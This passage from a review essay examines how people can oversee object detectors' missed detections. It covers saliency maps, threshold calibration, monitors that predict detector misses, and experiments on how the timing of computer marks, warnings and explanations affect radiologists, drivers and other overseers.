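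A useful explanation would differ for each row of the table. For a low score, it could give the score, the threshold, and a heat map of the evidence the detector found. The motorcycle's score of 0.13, against a threshold of 0.5, is probably more informative than its map. The detector still produces a candidate in these cases, so software could show it to an overseer who doesn't know the object is there, but it would also show many wrong candidates.

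Some of the low scores in the second row come from objects that the detector mistook for another class. These objects account for 12.2% of all misses by Faster R-CNN and 9.5% of those by RetinaNet. In these cases the screen may well show a box with the wrong label, and an engineer can compare the saliency maps for the two classes. In one of Petsiuk's examples, the surroundings led a detector to label a television as a microwave.

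When duplicate removal deletes a correct box, an engineer needs to know which other box caused the deletion, how much the two overlapped and what each scored. A heat map of the object doesn't show any of this. *Gradient-Based Instance-Specific Visual Explanations for Object Specification and Object Discrimination* (2024) instead compares the heat maps of two overlapping boxes to judge whether they show the same object, so that the detector can avoid deleting the box around a separate object.

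When a box is badly placed, the difference between the saliency maps for the true box and the displayed box can show what went wrong. Petsiuk and colleagues found that one box around an umbrella was too long because the detector had included the handle. An explanation has the least information to draw on when the detector had no suitable candidate box. For a two-stage detector, it could at least show whether the first stage gave the region a low objectness score.

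Some misses have causes that are not in the image. *Can Its Own Misses Teach an MLLM to Find Small Brain Metastases?* (2026) sorts the tumours that an AI system missed on brain scans into four groups. In the first, the system never received a slice of the scan containing the tumour. In the second, it found the tumour but ranked it below the threshold. In the third, it missed the tumour, but another copy of the model, trained the same way from a different random start, found it. In the fourth, none of the copies recognised the tumour. Nothing about the tumours in the third group explains why one copy found them and the other didn't, so a saliency map would do little to help a radiologist learn which tumours the system misses.

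An overseer also can't tell from the display why a detector missed an object. Miller and colleagues found that most misses that looked like placement errors came from the classifier. The causes also change with the setting. In images from underground robots, 83% to 95% of misses were objects that the detector took for background, while for a robot that viewed objects from odd angles, the main problem was confusion between classes. An engineer who has studied misses on ordinary photographs would have to repeat the work for night driving or a new scanner.

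### Testing whether a map is faithful

A heat map can look convincing without reflecting what the detector does, so researchers test whether it is faithful, meaning that the regions it highlights affect the detector's output. In the deletion test, a program removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the brightest part of the map, and records the score at each step. If the map is faithful, the score falls quickly and the area under the score curve is small. The table gives an invented example for a car with a score of 0.90.

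| Share of pixels deleted | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the map's order | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| In random order | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The insertion test does the reverse, adding the brightest regions to an empty or blurred image, so a larger area is better. On everyday photographs, D-RISE scored 0.562 on insertion, compared with 0.456 for a plain gradient map, but it was only slightly better on deletion, at 0.044 compared with 0.046. Petsiuk and colleagues calculated these scores only for objects that the detector had found.

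The result also depends on how the program deletes the pixels. Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025), in *On Thin Ice*, tested a detector that finds seals in drone photographs. Masking the seal made the detector lose it in 97% of cases, replacing it with noise in 80%, and blurring it in 21%. They warn that edited images are unlike the detector's training data, so part of the drop in detections may come from the editing rather than the loss of evidence.

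The deletion test measures little for a missed object because the score is already low. If the motorcycle's score starts at 0.13, it can fall by at most 0.13. It would be more useful to know whether removing something raises the score. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) found such a case in a classifier that searches radio telescope data for signs of alien technology. The author planted artificial signals and made Grad-CAM maps for the ones the classifier missed. For two of the three types of missed signal, erasing the regions that the map ranked highest raised the score more than erasing random regions did. In one of those types, this happened in 10 of 12 samples. In these cases, it would be wrong to read the bright regions as evidence for a signal, because they were lowering the score.

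### When people and the detector use the same features

People may learn nothing from even a faithful saliency map. Liu and colleagues recorded where people looked while searching driving scenes for vehicles, with 49 people viewing one set of 160 images and 27 viewing another. They then treated the gaze records as saliency maps for YOLOv5s. On the insertion test, the gaze maps were more faithful than the maps from existing methods, although the participants knew nothing about the detector. On the deletion test, FullGrad-CAM did better when only a small area had been removed, but the gaze maps had the better final score.

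This fits Qi's finding that people already looked at the parts of a vehicle that mattered to the detector. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, also adjusted saliency maps to look more like human attention. The maps became more faithful for object detectors but less faithful for image classifiers, which suggests that classifiers depend more on features that people don't look at. That may be why maps helped Alqaraawi's participants, who were predicting a classifier's output, but not Qi's.

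Comparing saliency maps may also fail to show which object a detector missed. The two cars in the earlier example, with scores just above and just below the threshold, may both owe their scores to the same features, such as the wheels and windscreen, so both maps would highlight those features. The gradient formulas also rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, so a weak score can produce a map as bright as a strong one.

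Saliency maps could be more helpful when a detector depends on something people wouldn't expect. Petsiuk and colleagues trained a detector on photographs in which they put a blue dot at the corner of every box containing a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot as the cause. On photographs without dots, the detector's accuracy on hydrants fell by about 11%.

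A user who had seen maps of this detector's hits could have guessed that it would struggle without the dot. Petsiuk and colleagues also found less artificial cases, such as a detector that used the tap to find the sink, and detections of people that depended mostly on the upper body. An overseer who knew about this reliance on the upper body might watch more carefully for pedestrians whose upper body is hidden. Maps of the objects a detector finds could therefore teach people something about the ones it misses, but no experiment seems to have tested whether they do.

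### Recent tools for explaining errors

Recent explanation tools mostly deal with errors in which the detector still draws a box. The seal study reviewed false alarms and found that the detector mistook black ice for seals. Its successor, *Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026), explains detections of several animals in one image at once, but its formula includes only boxes that score above the threshold. *EIVE* (2026), which produces maps for detection transformers, a newer family of detectors, analyses objects whose box is well placed but has the wrong label.

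*PhaseWin* (2026) does evaluate missed objects separately. Its method is one of several that search for the image regions with the greatest effect on the output by testing many combinations. On objects that the detector had misclassified, one version needed about 477 detector runs per image, compared with 10,100 for a simple step-by-step search. On missed objects, search methods gave substantially more informative maps than gradients or random masks, but this was measured by an automated score, which doesn't show whether the maps would be informative to a person.

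*VISLIX* (2025) explains errors in words. For a missed dog, its explanation lists an object blocking the dog's face, the partly visible body, dark lighting and the close-up view. All four are reasonable guesses from the picture, but finding out which of them mattered would require changing the image and running the detector again. The researchers also marked some explanations, including one for a false alarm, as obviously incorrect.

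*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that masking is a poor way to explain why a classifier found no tumour, since there is no location for the masks to reveal. Its method creates a new image, as close as possible to the original, that would change the classifier's answer. Unlike D-RISE, this doesn't require knowing where the tumour is, so a radiologist could request such an image for any unmarked scan. But the method would also produce one for a healthy scan, and in the earlier screening example 9,443 of the 9,449 unmarked scans are healthy. The radiologist would have to judge whether the new image had strengthened a faint real tumour or added one to healthy tissue.

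None of these tools appears to have been tested on people who had to notice or predict missed objects. The existing user studies asked people which maps they preferred, and someone can prefer a map without learning anything from it about where the detector will fail. Petsiuk and colleagues showed 32 online workers pairs of D-RISE maps, one for each of two detectors, for 242 objects that both detectors had found. The workers rated the more accurate detector's map as better in 50.2% of responses and the other detector's in 27.4%. Padmanabhan and colleagues asked 52 people to compare maps from different methods, again for objects the detector had found.

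Qi's experiment came closer because it measured what people could predict, but it used maps that typically leave missed objects blank. In a training session, the true boxes are available because the experimenters have to mark the misses anyway. They could use those boxes to make D-RISE maps of the missed vehicles and show them next to maps of the detected vehicles. This would be unlikely to help if the two kinds of map look alike, as the example of the two cars suggests they often would.

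## Warning the overseer where the detector may have missed something

A saliency map can explain why a detector missed an object only after someone has found the object. A warning has to come earlier, so it must use signals a computer can calculate without knowing the object is there. The detector's rejected boxes are the obvious place to start, because for most missed objects the detector proposed a box but scored it too low to report.

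### Showing the boxes that scored too low

A display with two thresholds could draw a solid box around any detection scoring above 0.5 and a thin dashed box around any scoring between 0.1 and 0.5. The missed motorcycle in Padmanabhan and colleagues' example, which scored 0.13, would then have had a dashed box. The detector already computes the boxes and their scores, so this needs no new model.

The table applies the idea to the earlier example of 100 vehicles, using the high threshold for solid boxes and the low one for dashed boxes.

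| What the overseer sees | Boxes | Vehicles | Wrong boxes | Share of boxes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid box | 95 | 85 | 10 | 89% |
| Dashed box | 59 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Nothing | 0 | 6 | 0 | |

If the developers lowered the threshold instead, all 154 boxes would look the same. With two styles, the solid boxes stay as trustworthy as before, and the dashed ones mark places worth a second look. Separating them could limit the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms make people slower to act on true ones.

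The overseer would still have to inspect 59 dashed boxes to find nine vehicles. In the experiment by de Witte and colleagues, wrong boxes slowed people down even though they were at random places. A detector's weak candidates tend to sit on things that look a little like vehicles, so each wrong box would probably take longer to reject than a randomly placed one.

Dashed boxes would not show some misses, including those that Miller and colleagues traced to a missing candidate or to duplicate removal. Similarly, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* found that 11% to 18% of the real objects in driving images had no matching box from the detector YOLOv8x, even when the researchers kept every box that scored at least 0.001.

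The same researchers trained a small model that uses the detector's outputs to estimate the probability that each box is real. Adding up the chances that each displayed box is wrong gives an estimate of the number of false alarms on the screen, without anyone labelling the image. For example, five dashed boxes that each have a 20% chance of being real would include about four false alarms. On ordinary driving images, the probabilities were accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point on average. In fog they were too low, and 17% of the boxes given about a 9% chance were real. A display that used these probabilities would therefore understate the chance that its dashed boxes are real in fog, when the overseer most needs them.

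### Choosing a threshold for a set miss rate

Somebody has to decide how low the lower threshold should go. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that sets it from a limit on misses, which the user chooses. It takes three steps:

1. Collect n labelled images, called the calibration set, that resemble the ones the detector will see in use.
2. For each possible threshold, work out the share of real objects that the detector misses in each image, and average these shares to get R.
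3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,R + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here α is the limit on the expected share of missed objects. The term 1/(n+1) allows for the worst case, in which the detector misses everything in the next image. With 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 5%, R must be at most (0.05 × 1,001 − 1)/1,000, or 4.9%. The allowance matters more with small calibration sets. With 49 images and a limit of 10%, for example, R must be at most 8.2%.

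In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) applied this method to a detector that marks nodules on lung scans. They set the limit at 10% and compared the result with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Radiologists often disagree about what counts as a nodule, so the researchers repeated the test with stricter and looser definitions.

| Nodules that count as real | Sensitivity at 0.5 | False marks per scan at 0.5 | Sensitivity with the conformal threshold | False marks per scan with the conformal threshold |
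|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by at least three radiologists | 90% | 1.7 | 91% | 2.3 |
| Marked by at least two | 83% | 2.1 | 91% | 14.2 |
| Marked by at least one | 71% | 1.7 | 91% | 118.4 |

The method stayed within its limit each time, but it does not control the number of false marks. The detector had learned only from nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, so it could find the more doubtful ones only by marking almost everything. Hulsman and colleagues acknowledge that more than a hundred false marks per scan would not help a radiologist in practice.

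They suggest telling radiologists that the guarantee means the model will miss at most a certain percentage of nodules per scan, on average over future scans. The words "on average" are easy to overlook, but a 5% average is consistent with a detector that finds everything in 95 images out of 100 and nothing in the other five. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, point out that the guarantee does not hold for every image or every calibration set. A guarantee for each image is impossible without further assumptions.

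The guarantee's definition of a miss also matters. One definition that Andéol and colleagues use requires only that the detector display as many boxes as there are objects, wherever those boxes are. A detector could satisfy it with a box on a lamp post and none on the pedestrian. An overseer needs a definition that requires a matching box on each object.

The average covers only images like those in the calibration set, which is a serious restriction for a car. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* tested a 20% limit on misses under changing conditions. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On a collection of bad-weather photographs, the detector missed 25% of objects in fog with a single threshold for all weather.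 Separate thresholds kept misses at about 19% in every type of weather, with only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

To use separate thresholds, the car has to identify the conditions it is in, but the researchers could not recognise fog from the camera alone. Also, if 11% to 18% of objects never get a matching box from the detector, no threshold can bring misses down to 5%.

### Watching the detector's internal activity

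Rating the displayed boxes more carefully doesn't help an overseer notice objects that have no box. The method in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates the probability that each displayed box is wrong but doesn't cover missed objects, so an overseer could see a low error probability on every box even when the detector has missed a cyclist.

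Researchers have therefore built monitors, which are separate programs that read the detector's internal activity and look for signs of a miss. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes an early monitor for traffic sign detectors. When a detector misses a sign, some part of its internal feature maps usually still responds strongly at that location. The monitor collects the strongly responding regions where the detector drew no box, and a classifier predicts whether each one contains a missed sign. *Introspective False Negative Prediction for Black-Box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to predict missed objects for driving detectors whose inner workings can't be accessed.

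Many newer monitors assess the whole image at once. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) describe one called Layer Feature Attention. To train it, they run a trained detector on labelled driving images it has not seen. They label an image an error if any real object has no box of the right class with an IoU of at least 0.5, and correct otherwise.

The monitor then learns to predict this label from four layers of the detector's network. Early layers respond to fine detail and later ones to larger patterns. The monitor averages each channel over the whole image, which reduces each layer to a list of numbers, and a small network learns how much weight to give each layer. Because averaging discards position, the monitor makes one prediction for the whole frame and can flag that the detector missed something, but not where. The 2019 sign monitor kept position information, so it could point to a location.

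The table shows how Layer Feature Attention performed with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the newer DETR, on two driving image datasets, KITTI and BDD100K. AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a higher error score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Images and detector | AUROC | Error frames the monitor failed to flag |
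|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.91 | 21% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 20% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.80 | 13% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.72 | 3% |

The monitor in the last row has the fewest unflagged errors and the worst AUROC, which suggests that it caught so many errors by flagging a large share of all frames. Keser and Knoll do not report how many correct frames it flagged, but they do report its F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Working backwards from that score gives a precision of about 69%, so roughly three in ten flags were false.

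Some false flags came from frames where the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the human annotators had not labelled. Keser and Knoll suggest that the monitor was detecting gaps in the labels. For an overseer these would still be false alarms, since the detector had not missed the objects.

The labelling rule also makes errors very common. Suppose a detector finds 94% of vehicles and its misses are independent. The chance that it misses at least one is 46% in a frame with ten vehicles (1 − 0.94¹⁰) and 71% in a frame with 20. In busy traffic, a perfect monitor trained on this rule would flag most frames, often because the detector missed a distant parked car.

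In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) used a narrower rule for their monitor of a lidar detector, counting only road users up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. Under this rule, 15% of the test frames contained a miss. The monitor summarises the detector's activity over several successive frames, because problems such as a growing obstruction often develop gradually. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one frame at a time.

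Yatbaz and colleagues also tested a simple monitor that treats a frame as suspicious when the detector's highest confidence score is low. It did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. They think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one that the detector detects with high confidence. For the same reason, a driver would be wrong to take a few confident boxes as a sign that the detector was working well.

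A version of the monitor that predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead did almost as well as one that judged the current frame (0.687 against 0.692). A warning that early gives an alert driver enough time to start braking. However, some of this result may come from misses that were already under way when the monitor made its prediction.

### When the warning itself is wrong

A monitor may only move the problem, because it has misses and false alarms of its own that someone would have to watch for. Yatbaz and colleagues give figures that show how large the problem is. They report the share of good frames that their monitor flags at different settings, and their test set contained 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without. The table's other columns follow from these numbers.

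| Miss frames caught | Good frames flagged | Flags in total | Flags that are right | Miss frames with no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 1,678 | 27% | 459 |
| 80% | 50% | 3,295 | 22% | 184 |
| 95% | 76% | 4,744 | 18% | 46 |

The monitor can still be useful despite its errors. At the 50% setting, a flag raises the chance of a miss from 15% to 27%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 11%. At the 95% setting, the absence of a flag lowers it to under 4%, but the monitor flags 79% of all frames, so a driver would learn little from each warning. Even at the 50% setting, the monitor falsely flags about 24 frames a minute, though many of them would be consecutive and a car could merge them into one warning.

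Under the threshold rule, responding to a flag that is right 27% of the time is worthwhile if ignoring a real miss is at least 2.7 times as bad as responding to a false flag. That condition is easy to meet if the response is minor, such as the software leaving a slightly larger gap to the car ahead. Warning a person is a greater burden because it takes their attention, which false alarms can wear out. At least 73% of these flags would be false, compared with 44% of the alerts that slowed people down in Dixon and colleagues' experiment. A monitor this weak is probably more useful as an input to the car's software, or for choosing which recordings engineers should review, than as a dashboard warning light.

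Developers can also control the monitor's own miss rate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) uses calibration to limit how many fires a whole-image alarm fails to report. The same approach would work for a monitor of missed road users, again only in familiar conditions. But calibration can't make the monitor better at separating error frames from good ones. To miss no more than 5% of the error frames, Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor would have to falsely flag about three-quarters of the good ones.

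A monitor that reads the detector's internal activity can share its weaknesses. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to avoid this by comparing the detector's internal features with a description of the same image from DINO, a separate, general-purpose vision model. They flagged the image when the two disagreed, using a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms on a validation set.

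On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of the people in images that the monitor accepted. The monitor removed many of the images on which the detector did worst, but the detector still missed about one person in six in the rest. The same threshold did much worse on unfamiliar pictures. In accepted images, the detector found 71.4% of the people when there was rain, snow or fog, and an average of 34.2% across six unfamiliar types of picture, most of them artistic, such as sketches and tattoos. The artistic pictures matter little for road safety, but they show that a monitor can accept images in which the detector has missed most of the people.

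### Describing the conditions in which misses cluster

Snow or darkness usually lasts much longer than a single frame, so engineers who know that a detector misses more cars in snow can tell drivers before the journey. *VISLIX* is a tool that helps engineers find such conditions in a labelled set of test images. It works in four steps:

1. For each miss and false alarm, it crops the object and a larger region around it, and converts both crops into lists of numbers that capture what they look like.
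2. It groups errors that look alike, leaving out isolated ones.
3. One AI model answers questions about the weather, the lighting and anything blocking the object, and a language model turns the answers into a description of the whole group.
4. Engineers inspect the groups and can type in conditions of their own to test.

Six engineers and researchers with experience in driver assistance tried the tool. One suspected that a car detector performed poorly in snow and searched for cars in snowy weather. The search returned eight misses and five false alarms, and the tool calculated a sensitivity of 27%, compared with 78% on the whole test set. But a sensitivity of 27% with eight misses implies that the detector found only three of 11 cars, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 61%.

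The calculation probably also makes snow look worse for the detector than it is. The search covers only the detector's errors, and the tool then adds detected cars that look very similar to those errors. A car that the detector found easily in light snow might look too different from the errors to be included. An engineer would need to test the detector on a larger set of snowy images before warning drivers about snow.

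The written explanations need checking too. Two of the six experts found that they could be too superficial to give the specific reason for an error. In one case, the tool attributed a dog detector's false alarms to confusion with towels and pillows, when the more likely cause was that these objects were covering part of a dog.

Some misses depend on where an object is in the image rather than on what the object or the weather looks like. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt describes, by using an image generator to insert a robot at random places on the road in a street photograph. The detector consistently overlooked the robot in certain regions of the image. A tool that groups errors by appearance might not find this pattern, and a driver would have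 no reason to suspect it.

An overseer can use a description of a detector's misses only if it singles out a small part of the work. Snow, for example, is a small part of driving in many places. But one of the largest groups of misses that *VISLIX* found for the car detector consisted of cars partly hidden by other cars, which appear on almost any city street. A warning about them would add little to what a driver already does.

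Radiologists have more time than drivers to use this kind of advice. In the earlier screening example, the detector missed six cancers in the 9,449 scans it left unmarked. Suppose that 40% of those scans show dense breasts and that four of the six cancers are among them. A reader who searched only the dense scans with extra care would look at about 945 scans for each cancer, compared with 1,575 if they searched all the unmarked scans that way. The other two cancers would be among the remaining 5,700 or so scans, which the advice had made seem safer.

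## How display timing, warnings and training change what overseers miss

A hospital or carmaker that can't improve its detector can still change when people see the marks, what it tells them about the detector's errors and how it trains them. Researchers have tested such changes mostly on medical images. The changes help with marks in the wrong place, but much less with objects that have no mark.

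### Searching before the marks appear

A bright box draws the eye, so a reader who sees the computer's marks straight away may not search the rest of the scan properly. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether it helps to hide the marks until the reader has searched. The 20 participants, students with no medical background, first learned to recognise tumours on mammograms. They then judged 1,000 images in each of two sessions, and one image in ten contained a tumour that Kunar had copied in from another patient's scan.

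The marks were simulated too. Of the 100 tumours, 60 had a mark in the right place, 20 had a mark only in the wrong place and 20 had no mark. A quarter of the healthy images had a false mark.

In one session, students saw the marks together with the image. In the other, they gave an answer, then saw any marks and answered again. They missed 29% of the tumours when the marks appeared with the image and 21% when the marks came later, with no significant difference in false alarms. The effect depended on where the mark was.

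| Tumour | What happened when the marks came later |
|---|---|
| Mark in the right place | Students missed more (11%, up from 6%) |
| Mark only in the wrong place | Students missed significantly fewer |
| No mark | No significant difference |

The clear gain was on tumours with a misplaced mark, and some of it may not be real. Students only reported whether a tumour was present or absent, so a student who mistook the misplaced mark for a tumour still scored a hit if the image had a real tumour elsewhere. But if showing the marks later had made students more likely to believe a wrong mark, they would also have raised more false alarms on healthy images with marks, and they didn't.

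Delaying the marks also led students to dismiss more of the correct ones. Kunar suggests that people stick to their first answer. In the earlier screening example, the detector marks 54 of 60 cancers. If delaying the marks made radiologists miss an extra 5% of the marked cancers, they would lose 2.7. To make up for this, they would have to find 2.7 more of the six unmarked cancers, a gain of 45 percentage points. With a weak detector that marks only 30 of the 60, a gain of 5 points on the unmarked cancers would be enough. Kunar's simulated detector was weak, so the experiment favoured showing the marks later.

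The students also took only about 1.3 seconds over their first answer, far less than the readers in Taib and colleagues' study. Experienced readers may be better at keeping to their own judgment when marks appear immediately, and so may gain less from a delay.

Knowing that marks are coming can also make people search less carefully. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers covered less of the image on their first look if they knew they would see marks afterwards. Kunar's students still did better overall when the marks came later, but not on unmarked tumours, where a careful first search should have helped most. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required radiologists to read the scan alone before checking the marks from traditional detection tools.

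Radiologists can search an image before they see the detector's marks, and so can engineers who review recorded drives, but drivers can't do this on the road.

### Showing a mark only on request

In another of Kunar's experiments, students could choose whether to see the marks after giving their first answer. They asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and the difference between images with a tumour (40%) and those without (35%) could be due to chance. They missed 32% of the tumours, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but their false alarm rate was 17% rather than 30%. The students were not very engaged, since Kunar discarded 14% of the responses, nearly all because they came in under a fifth of a second. Radiologists might ask for help more often, though they would still have to judge when they needed it.

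Samulski and colleagues (2010) tested a more precise kind of request in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*. Readers clicked on a spot that looked suspicious, and if the detection tool had marked it, the workstation showed its outline and a score for how likely it was to be cancer. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

Four radiologists and five other trained readers judged 120 cases, each with and without this help. Forty cases had a cancer that radiologists had missed at the original screening but could see when they looked back. With help, the readers located 34.8% of the cancers at low false alarm rates, up from 25.1%, or about four more of the 40. They took about 85 seconds per case either way. The radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, a smaller gain than the other readers made, and one of the four did worse with help.

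Because the marks stayed hidden until readers clicked, readers saw only about half of the tool's 546 false marks. But on average, they also neither clicked on nor reported five of the 41 marks that were on a cancer. Visible marks might have drawn their attention to those five. Samulski and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent oversights. They designed it for cancers that readers see but wrongly dismiss, which they consider the more common error.

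This method might also help with some of the detector's misses, because a reader who never sees a scan "without marks" has less reason to stop searching early. But the tool missed seven of the 40 cancers. Clicking on a missed tumour shows nothing, and the reader may take that as a sign that the spot is harmless. Some of Alberdi and colleagues' readers may have made the same inference.

### Warning people that marks can be wrong

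*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) describes three experiments, each with 40 students. Before searching similar mammograms, half the students in each experiment read about the benefits of the computer's marks and half read about their drawbacks.

| Experiment | Images with a tumour | Warning about the costs | Effect on tumours missed | Effect on false alarms |
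|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Marks can make you miss a cancer if used wrongly | None | None |
| 2 | 50% | Marks are often wrong, so ignore them | Fewer, but only where the mark was misplaced | Fewer on images with a false mark |
| 3 | 10% | Same as in experiment 2 | None | Fewer on images with a false mark |

A mild warning had no effect. A strong warning helped people reject false marks, but it didn't help them find more tumours when tumours were rare. The reduction in missed tumours in experiment 2 was only just significant (p = .04). No message changed how many tumours students missed when there was no mark.

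The strong warning may fail with rare targets because it makes people more sceptical in general. In experiment 3, students who read it were less willing to report a tumour. That reduces false alarms but doesn't help people find faint tumours, since they already demand too much evidence when targets are rare.

Kunar and Watson also had no group that read a neutral message. The unwarned students read that the marks were accurate and that they should use them, so some of the difference could come from this praise increasing their trust rather than the warning reducing it. No group worked without marks, so it is unclear whether the warned students did as well as they would have done without them.

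Even students told to ignore the marks did worse when the marks were wrong. A hospital would be unlikely to give that instruction, because it would defeat the purpose of buying the tool. It might be more useful to warn staff about scans without marks, for example by telling them that the tool misses one cancer in ten, mostly in dense tissue. Kunar and Watson didn't test such a warning.

Experiment 1 also gives some evidence on why people miss tumours outside the marks. Students who noticed a mass had to say whether it was cancerous or benign, and they were more likely to call a cancer benign if there was a mark elsewhere in the image. This fits the idea that readers sometimes see a tumour but dismiss it because the tool hasn't marked it.

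### Telling people how often the detector is wrong

A developer can give users the error rates instead of a general warning. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested this with 70 people who searched sonar images of the seabed for mines. Software drew a box wherever it detected a mine. At one setting, it raised false alarms on 12% of the images without mines and missed 22% of the mines. At the other, it raised false alarms on 24% and missed 10%. Both settings were right on 83% of images. Before each block, half of the participants learned the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. They were also told, in general terms, that the software might find more or fewer mines.

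Participants who knew the false alarm rate trusted the software more and were more consistent in how much evidence they needed to report a mine. The others reported mines more readily when the software raised more false alarms. But knowing the rate did not help participants tell mines from other objects. After some practice, participants were right on 84% of images without the software and 81% to 82% with it, so the software gave them no advantage.

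The result is reasonable. People can use a false alarm rate to judge how much to doubt a box, but not which boxes to doubt. A miss rate would be even harder to use, because it applies to objects the user hasn't seen.

How a developer words the rate also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants sorted invented tissue samples as positive or negative for a made-up disease, according to which colour of cell was more common. An AI labelled every sample and was always wrong about one type, in which the colours were split 60 to 40. The table shows how often people got that type wrong when they could see the AI's labels.

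| What the warned group read | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| AI can make errors (here the AI gave false positives) | 15% | 35% |
| AI can make errors (here the AI gave false negatives) | 19% | 24% |
| AI can make errors (repeated with new participants) | 32% | 35% |

A group who read the same fact stated as accuracy, that 80% of the recommendations were correct, got 20% wrong. Stating the error rate may therefore work better, although the difference between the two groups was not significant. The general warning seemed to work in one experiment but made almost no difference in the next, where people without AI got only 4% wrong. It did have some lasting benefit, because after the AI was gone, people who had read the warning repeated the AI's mistake on 15% of these samples, compared with 24% for people who hadn't.

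People can also know how often an AI is wrong and still follow its wrong advice. In the first experiment, participants who had received no information guessed that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its wrong advice more than any other group. Knowing that some recommendations are wrong doesn't help people much if they can't tell which ones.

Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between false positives and false negatives, but this may not mean that warnings work equally well on an object detector's misses and false alarms. Their AI labelled every sample it considered healthy "Negative", whereas an object detector that misses a tumour shows nothing. A false "Negative" is closer to the spoken verdict of "Normal" in Bernstein and colleagues' study, because both give people a statement they can doubt.

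Carmakers' reminders that the driver must stay alert are general warnings of this kind, but none of these experiments involved a moving road.

### Explaining the output

A study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gives little support for the idea that explaining each output helps people tell which outputs are wrong. The researchers showed clinicians nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone.

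According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. Predictions from a standard AI raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with image-based explanations. Systematically biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations, and the gain from explaining the biased predictions was not significant. Two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that an AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, so many may not have been looking for a pattern of errors.

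Written explanations had more encouraging results in another experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no help. The others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images: a diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

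Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help, 9.7 points over the list and 7.2 points over a plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors.

Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the list 80% of the time and the step-by-step reasoning 30% of the time. They followed a wrong plain diagnosis 31% of the time, so the reasoning showed no visible advantage over a plain diagnosis in catching errors.

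Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning over a plain diagnosis may have come from more accurate advice, since the model was right on 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for the reasoning after adjusting for this, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases on which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong.

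Neither experiment involved finding objects in an image. Spitzer and colleagues treat lesion detection as a different task, in which the reader has to search for something and locate it. Their radiologists already knew that the patient was ill, and the model always gave a diagnosis that they could check. Written reasons could probably help with a detector's false alarms. If the reason written beside a box is "mass with spiky edges", a radiologist can look at the edges and disagree.

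When software misses something, it could at most explain why it marked nothing. Telling the radiologist that the tissue in one part of the breast was too dense to assess might help by directing their search. A fluent paragraph on why the scan looks healthy could make them even less likely to search it. I can find no experiment that compares the two kinds of explanation, and Spitzer and colleagues did not test scans with nothing marked.

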